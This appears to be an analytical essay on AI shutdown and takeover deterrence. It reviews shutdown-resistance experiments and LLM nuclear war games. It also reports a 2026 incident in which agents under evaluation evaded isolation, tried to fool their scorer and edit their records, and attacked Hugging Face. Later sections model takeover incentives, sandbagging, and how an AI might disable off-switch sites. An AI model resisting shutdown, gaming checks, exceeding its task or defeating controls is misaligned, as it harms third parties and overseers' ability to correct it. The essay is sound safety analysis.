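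The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

These results could reflect a drive for self-preservation or ambiguity about which of two instructions to follow. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind investigated both explanations in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, using a similar set-up and mainly the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times and counted anything except immediate obedience as a failure, even a pause to save work. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage, so the two studies' figures aren't comparable.

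| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | How often it obeyed at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |

When Gemini disobeyed after the advance warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. It always obeyed when the shutdown came after it had handed in its answers. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, never resisted in 500 runs of each version with the clearest instructions. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) likewise treats shutdown resistance as a by-product of trying to finish a task, not a sign of self-awareness.

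The fourth row of the table comes closest to testing whether a worse threat provokes more resistance, and it shows no increase. But the researchers added the threat of a wipe only to the version with the clearest instructions, which Gemini already obeyed every time. The threat might have mattered more with instructions it followed less consistently. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or up to about 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns.

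In the comments, one critic said the researchers had explained the behavior without making it less worrying. The critic argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish a task is following the reasoning safety researchers have feared for decades, and that developers can't write an instruction against every bad idea that helps with a task. One of the researchers replied that a goal a user gives a model for one session is importantly different from a goal the model carries everywhere, because if people can choose the goal, they can also tell the model that shutdown comes first.

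Both sides can therefore accept that these models resisted shutdown to finish their tasks. They disagree about how easily instructions can prevent this. If one sentence in the instructions is enough, an off-switch gives these systems very little reason to fight. But that remedy relies on obedience, so it is least dependable with a misaligned AI, which is where people need it most.

Another commenter thought that Palisade's original instructions had been clear enough, since a student told to let someone take their pen during a maths quiz wouldn't hide it. One of the researchers suggested an escape room as a better comparison. The problems were very easy and the shutdown message was dramatic, so a player might reasonably assume that getting round it was the real puzzle. Gemini's reasoning supports this, as it included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33%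 of the runs where it disobeyed without an advance warning, and in 89% of the rarer runs where it disobeyed despite one.

This suspicion could distort the results in either direction. A model that thinks a shutdown is part of a game may resist more than it would if it believed the shutdown was real, while one that thinks its developers are watching may behave better than it would unobserved. A careful AI would also avoid attempting a takeover until it was fairly sure that nobody was testing it.

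Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophe from Palisade's results. No model had to cause serious harm to stay on, the evidence comes from one study of one task, and most of the trouble came from Grok 4. His last point is right only for the versions of the task that included instructions to comply, since three models resisted nearly every time without them. Developers could avoid most of the resistance that Palisade found by always giving clear instructions, but they will sometimes forget to.

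### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London studied how models respond to threats against a country they lead, rather than threats to switch off the models themselves. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

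At least one side used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games escalated to threats against cities. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, but a rule that simulated accidents escalated it to all-out war.

Threats made an opponent back down only 25% of the time, and 18% of the time when a side had used a nuclear weapon. The few that worked came from players that had already shown they would carry out their threats. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest option any model chose was to return its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of all choices.

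GPT-5.2's behavior changed sharply when a game had a deadline.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which it used nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| Typical peak of escalation | Moving nuclear weapons forward | Threatening cities |
| Wins against the other two models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that its opponents learned to ignore it. When it faced a deadline and was about to lose for good, it escalated suddenly, and they weren't ready. This fits the worry that an AI which expects to lose everything anyway has no reason to hold back. Safety tests could miss this behavior, since the model would have passed a test based only on the games without deadlines. The games with deadlines also had different stories, however, so the deadlines may not explain all of the change.

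One of those stories was a version of Wohlstetter's gun duel. Both players read in the prompt that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". In this scenario, Gemini launched its all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. In another game with the same prompt, however, Claude noticed that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it chose to de-escalate.

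How far a model escalated seemed to depend on more than military advantage. When GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons, it tried to hit only military targets and avoid cities, whereas Gemini in one game threatened to destroy the enemy's population centres. If this carried over to an AI attacking people, its training might affect whether it chose a limited attack or a thorough one. But the simulated accidents still turned GPT-5.2's limited strikes into something much worse.

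The rules of the game explain some of the aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory, and it gained more when the difference in escalation was larger. Both armies suffered losses, but civilian deaths carried no penalty. A model trying to win therefore had little reason to concede, and several prompts included warnings that backing down would be disastrous. The rules also discounted threats against cities until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which may help explain why threats alone achieved so little.

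Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for much statistical confidence. He also had no human players to compare with the models, but he cites an earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues that did. They found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and that the models were very sensitive to how the researchers described the crisis.

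AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) objects to the games' premise, arguing that no leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine, that American law calls for a human in the loop, and that Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to keep AI out of launch decisions. These are good reasons not to expect the games' scenarios to happen, but they matter less for a takeover because a misaligned AI wouldn't wait for anyone to give it authority.

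A more serious problem is that the models had nothing of their own at stake. They were playing national leaders, and their training data included a lot of Cold War strategy. The games show that current models can reason fluently about credibility and first strikes, and that this ability doesn't make them yield to threats, but they are poor evidence of what a model would do if it were threatened itself.

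### An attack with no threat behind it

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents attacked a real target, and fear of shutdown seems to have had nothing to do with it. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each exercise required an agent to break into software through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. Some were impossible because the flaw didn't let anyone in.

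According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026), a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems, the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but many of those given impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat and found a way to communicate. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the proof without breaking into anything.

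They didn't use it, because they believed the automatic scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any of them that had cheated. So they tried to find out how the scorer worked, how to fool it, and how to alter their own records. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, the AI platform. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and that they joined the attack despite recognising that it went beyond their assigned tasks.

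OpenAI had never built the check that the agents were guarding against. The agents could have cheated successfully with what they already had, so the attack on Hugging Face was unnecessary even for their own goal.

The threat of disqualification did not deter the agents, because an agent with an impossible exercise would fail even if it was honest. Instead, the check they imagined gave them a reason to hide what they were doing and to attack a company that had no part in the test. Some also risked their own chances of passing by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others. If agents will make sacrifices like this, threatening to punish one of them may do little to restrain the group.

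The Hugging Face agents did this without any threat to their existence. If people promised never to switch off a well-behaved AI, it would have one less motive for attacking them, but these agents acted to get a better score. An AI that treats other people's property as a means to that end might treat their lives the same way, though this incident didn't test that.

Because the victim was real, the incident is better evidence than a staged crisis in at least one respect. The account of the agents' motives is less certain. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of it to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was missing from their data, and OpenAI could redact what they published. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging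 Face* that OpenAI released its own findings on the same day. METR's investigators had not seen those findings beforehand and did not try to confirm them.

### What if a rogue AI is irrational?

Deterrence and the first-strike argument both assume that an AI compares what it would gain by attacking with what it would lose. John Clark Levin doubts that a rogue AI would be that rational. He thinks that when current AIs defy people, it is usually because they have slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or deliberately malicious persona, and that the first systems with general human-level abilities will be similar enough to have the same fault. His example is an AI that runs a physics experiment, gets a result that upends its understanding of the world, and turns on humanity despite great harm and risk to itself.

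The evidence for this is mixed. The Hugging Face agents divided up the work, assigned tasks and tested their ideas, which doesn't look like madness. Gemini resisted shutdown so that it could submit its maths work. In both cases the systems reasoned fairly sensibly from a false belief or an unclear instruction. Levin's explanation, that the model fell into the role of the villain, seems to fit the blackmail better. If that is what happened, a threat could provoke an AI to fight back without any calculation, because threatened machines do so in so many stories.

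A mistaken AI and an irrational one may both respond to a threat that nobody made or overlook a real one. People can, at least in principle, correct a mistake by explaining the situation more clearly, and clearer instructions did correct Gemini's. But an explanation would be of little use to an AI in the state Levin describes.

Suppose 100 misaligned AIs are each able to attack, and 30 of them would do so for no good reason. A perfect threat could deter at most the other 70, and fear of an off-switch could provoke at most those same 70 into striking first. Better defences would work against all 100. If they cut an attack's chance of success from 80% to 40%, they would halve the number of successful takeovers among whichever AIs attacked, whatever their reasons.

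Irrationality would also weaken the case for keeping resistance modest to avoid provoking a thorough attack. An AI acting on a murderous delusion might try to kill everyone even if nobody could fight back, in which case people would have gained nothing by holding back to avoid alarming it.

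## Can people keep the power to resist without provoking an attack?

An AI that weighs its options will compare an attack with what it can expect if it behaves. Schelling made this point about threats in general in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A man with a gun who says "one more step and I shoot" also has to convince the other person that he won't shoot if they stop, because otherwise they have little reason to stop.

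An off-switch deters an AI best if the AI believes people won't use it without good cause. That is hard to believe now, because companies routinely retire models that have done nothing wrong.

Suppose an AI values a takeover at 100 and a failed attempt at 0, and gives itself an even chance of success. If it behaves and people leave it running, it gets 60. But it thinks there is a 40% chance that they will delete it anyway and leave it with nothing. Any one of the changes in the table would keep this AI peaceful.

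| What people change | Value of peace | Value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | **50** |
| They cut the chance of deleting a well-behaved AI to 10% | **54** | 50 |
| They store well-behaved AIs instead of deleting them, and the AI values this at 40 | **52** | 50 |
| They make peace worth 90 to a running AI | **54** | 50 |
| They cut an attack's chance of success to 30% | **36** | 30 |

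### Storing an AI instead of deleting it

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it had released to the public, for at least as long as the company exists. It did so partly for safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed about future models, but it didn't promise to act on those preferences.

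This promise is easy to believe, because storing a file costs a company very little. But storage may not be worth much to the AI, since a stored model isn't pursuing any goals. If the AI in the example thought it had only a 10% chance of ever running again, storage would be worth about 6 to it instead of 40. Peace would then be worth 38.4, and the AI would still attack.

The promise, like the backup shelters that Wittkotter and Yampolskiy propose, shouldn't benefit an AI that attacks. If this AI expected people to store it on the same terms after a failed takeover, attacking would be worth 70 to it instead of 50. People could keep a copy of an attacker for research, as long as the AI didn't expect them to let it pursue its goals again.

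A temporary pause is another alternative to deletion. Operators who see something suspicious could stop an AI for a day while they investigate, then restart it if they find nothing wrong. Suppose the AI loses 5 units of value if it is paused and 60 if it is deleted. A 40% chance of a pause is then an expected loss of 2, while a 10% chance of deletion is an expected loss of 6. People could therefore pause the AI four times as often as they would have deleted it, and its expected loss would still be smaller.

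### Penalties that leave something to lose

An AI that has already broken a rule may attack because it expects the worst penalty anyway. Suppose an AI has secretly copied itself to an outside server and thinks people have an 80% chance of finding out. If they would delete it for this, waiting is worth only 0.2 × 60 = 12. A takeover attempt with a 30% chance of success is worth 30, so the AI attacks. If the penalty would take away only 30 of the 60, waiting is worth 36 and the AI does not attack.

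A penalty that is too mild won't deter the copying. If a copy is worth 20 to the AI and the chance of discovery is 80%, the penalty has to be above 25 to deter it. The penalty also has to be below 37.5 to keep the AI from attacking afterwards. Any penalty between those figures does both. But if having the copy raised a takeover's chance of success to 40%, no penalty could do both, so people need to catch dangerous violations early.

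Salib and Goldstein want the penalty to depend on how far a violation would help an AI become ungovernable, even if the AI has done no harm yet. An AI might lose money or permission to do certain kinds of business, as a crooked lawyer loses his licence. They point out that such penalties are possible only if AIs have money and business to lose, and under current law they have neither.

### Trade as a reason for peace

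Under current law, an AI can't make an enforceable contract, and its owner can take anything it earns. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property, and sue people who harm them, all of which corporations already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals. If the AI couldn't own property, someone could confiscate the computing time, and if it couldn't sue, someone could threaten to destroy it unless it worked for nothing.

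The two sides couldn't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can still enforce small deals. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gets 3 from a completed trade and 1 from no trade. If nobody enforces the deal, a cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0, so neither side trades. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation, the cheat gets only 2, and both sides do better by keeping their word.

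A trade worth 3 looks trivial beside the 5,000 that a lone attacker gets in their original game. But an attack happens once, while the two sides can trade again and again. After 1,667 trades, each has earned 5,001. With enough trades, the game becomes:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI trades** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

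Attacking is no longer always the best choice. If either side, human or AI, is going to trade, the other does better by trading too.

A right not to be shut down doesn't have this effect because it only moves value from people to the AI. People would gain by breaking it, whereas they would lose something by breaking off a profitable trade. A company could also respect the right on paper while giving nearly all of its computers to a newer model, which Salib and Goldstein compare to starving the old one.

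Even with trade, each side still attacks if it is worried enough that the other will, because the new game is an assurance game. How worried it must be depends on how much the trade is worth.

| Value of trade to each side | The AI attacks if it thinks the chance of a human attack is |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | above about 0.1% |
| 6,000 | above 50% |
| 10,000 | above about 83% |
| 20,000 | above about 94% |

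At 1,667 trades, peace is possible but extremely fragile. Large gains from trade make it much more stable, and so would anything that made people less likely to attack.

Salib and Goldstein assume that the AI values later trades as much as earlier ones. They say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that peace needed more trades, but that is too optimistic. If the AI values each trade at a fraction δ of the one before, endless trade is worth

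3 / (1 − δ)

which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999 it is worth 3,000, however many trades there are. A steady risk that trade will end has the same effect, so a 0.1% chance of a breakdown after each trade would also be enough to make attacking more attractive. This might not matter if the two sides traded thousands of times a day, but it would matter a great deal if they traded once a month. The model also keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000, although trade would make people richer and give an attacker more to seize.

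Research on human conflict gives the idea some support. A 1999 review that Salib and Goldstein cite found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. There has been less violence between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups have long traded with each other. In one experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 and still went to war. These examples also involve people, who may keep their bargains partly because they want to fit in.

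### Would an AI keep to the law?

A commenter on *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that supports legal rights for AIs, compared the idea to preventing burglary by giving burglars the money. The commenter argued that an AI would look for ways to break whatever limits the law set. An AI that wants paperclips could get more of them by owning property, and more still by also secretly starting a pandemic and profiting from the aftermath.

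The post's author replied that an AI of roughly human ability would usually do better by buying paperclips than by stealing them, because people might imprison it or switch it off for stealing. The commenter then imagined an AI that could double its wealth by starting a pandemic, with a 40% chance that people would catch it. If they took everything it had when they caught it, the AI would end up with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its wealth on average, so it would go ahead. If the chance of detection were above 50%, it would lose wealth on average and would not start the pandemic.

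Letting AIs own property helps, because an AI with nothing to lose might risk an attack at almost any odds. But people would still need to catch criminals. The commenter also warned that some bargains would be extortion. An AI might agree not to release a pandemic if people paid it, then demand far more soon afterward.

### Trade could pay for a takeover

An AI could save its earnings from trade and spend them on weapons, political influence or making itself more capable. Salib and Goldstein accept that this might turn an AI that people had some chance of defeating into one they had no chance of defeating. They reply that such an AI would almost certainly have attacked anyway, so at worst trade delays the conflict.

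This is true in their prisoner's dilemma but not in general. An AI that feared losing might have stayed peaceful for years without any rights. Suppose that without trade, the chance of an attack is 50% and an attack would kill 1 billion people on average. With trade, the chance falls to 20%, but the AI is stronger and its attack would kill 4 billion. Expected deaths rise from 500 million to 800 million even though an attack is less likely. Trade would have to cut the chance of an attack below 12.5% to save lives.

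To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. AIs would also have to tell regulators how they used their computing power and hand over copies of their weights. They would have no general right to privacy or to copy themselves. These conditions are sensible, but they make peace less rewarding for an ambitious AI, which might also be much better at hiding violations than regulators are at detecting them.

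### What would people have to sell?

Trade keeps the peace only while people have something an AI would buy. Salib and Goldstein think people could remain useful even if AIs were better at every job. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer still hires the accountant, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

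Unlike the lawyer, an AI can copy itself, so it may never be short of time. It might instead be short of advanced chips. People don't need those chips to live, so it could then hire them to maintain its servers. If it were short of energy, it would compete with people for what they need to stay alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that it might then do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

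A similar problem arises even when people do useful work. If a worker saves an AI 10 units of energy but needs 12 to live, the AI has no economic reason to keep that worker alive. People without useful skills would have nothing to offer.

An AI could have reason to attack while people were still useful to it. Salib and Goldstein's result holds only if trade has no known end date. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would have a reason to attack just before it. Expecting this, each would have a reason to attack earlier still, and so on back to the first trade. An AI that could predict when robots would replace its last human workers might reason similarly.

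### Promises on both sides

Salib and Goldstein argue that people would respect AIs' property because confiscating it would end a profitable trade. Similarly, most governments don't let foreign companies vote but rarely tax them so heavily that they leave. But governments do sometimes destroy valuable trade. Salib and Goldstein mention that the Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants with Jewish ancestry, after which foreign merchants became reluctant to do business in Portugal.

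Humanity also cannot make the promise as a single party. *From Conflict to Coexistence* points out that the first advanced AI would face particular companies and governments, each with its own interests. A company might keep its word to an AI and then go bankrupt, or a new government might repeal the law that protected the AI.

Salib and Goldstein suggest giving AIs rights early, while they are still too weak to be dangerous. People could force such AIs to work for them, so choosing to trade instead would mean giving something up, which would show later, stronger AIs that people meant what they said. But Salib and Goldstein also expect people to override these rights if AIs did something frightening. That should reassure people, but it might alarm a well-behaved AI, which could lose everything because of another AI's crime. A rule that people would punish only the AIs responsible would help,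 if people could identify them.

An AI's promises become less reliable as it grows stronger. Goldstein notes in his work on war that trade may give a rising power less reason to demand new terms. But if the AI could eventually take everything at little risk, people could rely on its promise only as long as it wanted to keep trading.

### Switches that survive an attack

People could also make their off-switch harder to destroy, so that an attack would be less likely to succeed. As with missile submarines, the aim is for enough of the system to survive an attack that nobody needs to use it early for fear of losing it.

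Suppose people have one shutdown site with a 50% chance of surviving an AI's first strike, and a 2% chance each year of shutting the AI down by mistake. They could build ten such sites, each able to stop the AI everywhere. The table assumes that the sites fail independently.

| Arrangement | Chance that shutdown still works after an attack | Chance of a mistaken shutdown each year |
|---|---|---|
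| One site | 50% | 2% |
| Ten sites, any one can act | 99.9% | 18% |
| Ten sites, two must agree | 98.9% | 1.6% |
| Ten sites, three must agree | 94.5% | 0.09% |

Building more sites and letting any one of them act alone makes an attack almost hopeless, but it also makes mistaken shutdowns nine times as likely. Those mistakes could cut off hospitals and businesses, and they would give a peaceful AI more to fear. Requiring three sites to agree avoids most of these mistakes and keeps nearly all the protection.

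The weak point is the assumption that the sites are independent. A capable AI might find all ten, or one flaw they share. If there is a 20% chance it has a way to disable every site at once, the 94.5% falls to about 76%, and adding more sites of the same design can't raise it above 80%. The sites would need different equipment, different suppliers, and staff who don't all take orders from the same official. False alarms could also have a common cause, such as a convincing fake video of an attack.

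Spreading control of an AI's off switch among many people might give the AI a reason to kill them all. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's all-clear signal avoids this problem because the AI is shut down if the signal stops, so killing the people who send it would trigger the shutdown. But a missed signal could also shut down an AI that had done nothing wrong, so the system would need a grace period.

Salib and Goldstein also suggest making victory less valuable to an AI. A dead-man's switch could cripple production of the most advanced chips if an AI took over. Most ordinary computing uses simpler hardware, so they think losing this production might hurt an AI much more than it hurt people. The switch would do less to deter an AI that already had all the chips it needed.

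### Which promises could an AI check?

Goldstein proposes several other ways to prevent a war. One is to measure AI capabilities better, using tests of militarily relevant skills, war games, and research into how AI systems work internally. This would make people and AIs less likely to disagree about who would win. But an AI could deliberately do badly on the tests, and people would have a reason to strike first if accurate results showed that they were about to lose their advantage.

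Goldstein would therefore also limit how fast AIs improve and restrict their ability to improve other AIs. These limits would prevent the sudden shifts in power that make bargains collapse. They might also reassure an existing AI, because its owner would have less reason to replace it if no better model was coming. But an AI that wanted to improve itself would oppose the limits, and Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a little self-improvement would shift power slightly.

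He also suggests building AIs with many different designs, so that they find it harder to coordinate. He borrows Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who holds off a mob of twenty because nobody in the mob can organise a rush. Varying the designs gives a peaceful AI little new to fear. The agents that coordinated the attack on Hugging Face all came from one company, so they don't show how well very different AIs would cooperate.

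Goldstein also hopes that AIs could take part in democratic politics, because democracies almost never fight one another. But an AI can copy itself. If every copy had a vote, AIs could soon outvote people and take control of a country without attacking anyone.

The table compares the main proposals that depend on a promise, including Goldstein's ideas of a territory for AIs and a published "price list" for attacks.

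| Promise | Could an AI check it? | Would people keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Store retired models | Only partly, because people control the records | Probably, because it is cheap |
| Respect contracts and property | Yes, from court rulings and its own accounts | Probably, while trade is profitable |
| Cap AI capabilities | Only in systems it can inspect | Doubtful, because any developer could gain by cheating |
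| Retaliate only according to a price list | It can read the list, but can't test it in peacetime | Doubtful in the middle of a war |
| Leave AIs their own territory | Yes, by occupying it | Probably, if taking it back would be costly |

Territory is the most reliable of these promises for an AI, but largely because people would have given up much of their power to break the promise or to stop an attack launched from that territory. Storage and trade require people to give up less, but storage may be worth little to an AI and trade may not last.

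A shutdown system that requires several independent groups to agree is a promising compromise. No company could use it to shut down an old model just to save money, but it could still stop an AI that attacked. For an AI to trust this protection, companies would also have to give up the freedom to delete a working AI whenever they liked. They have commercial reasons to refuse, so governments would probably have to require them to do so.
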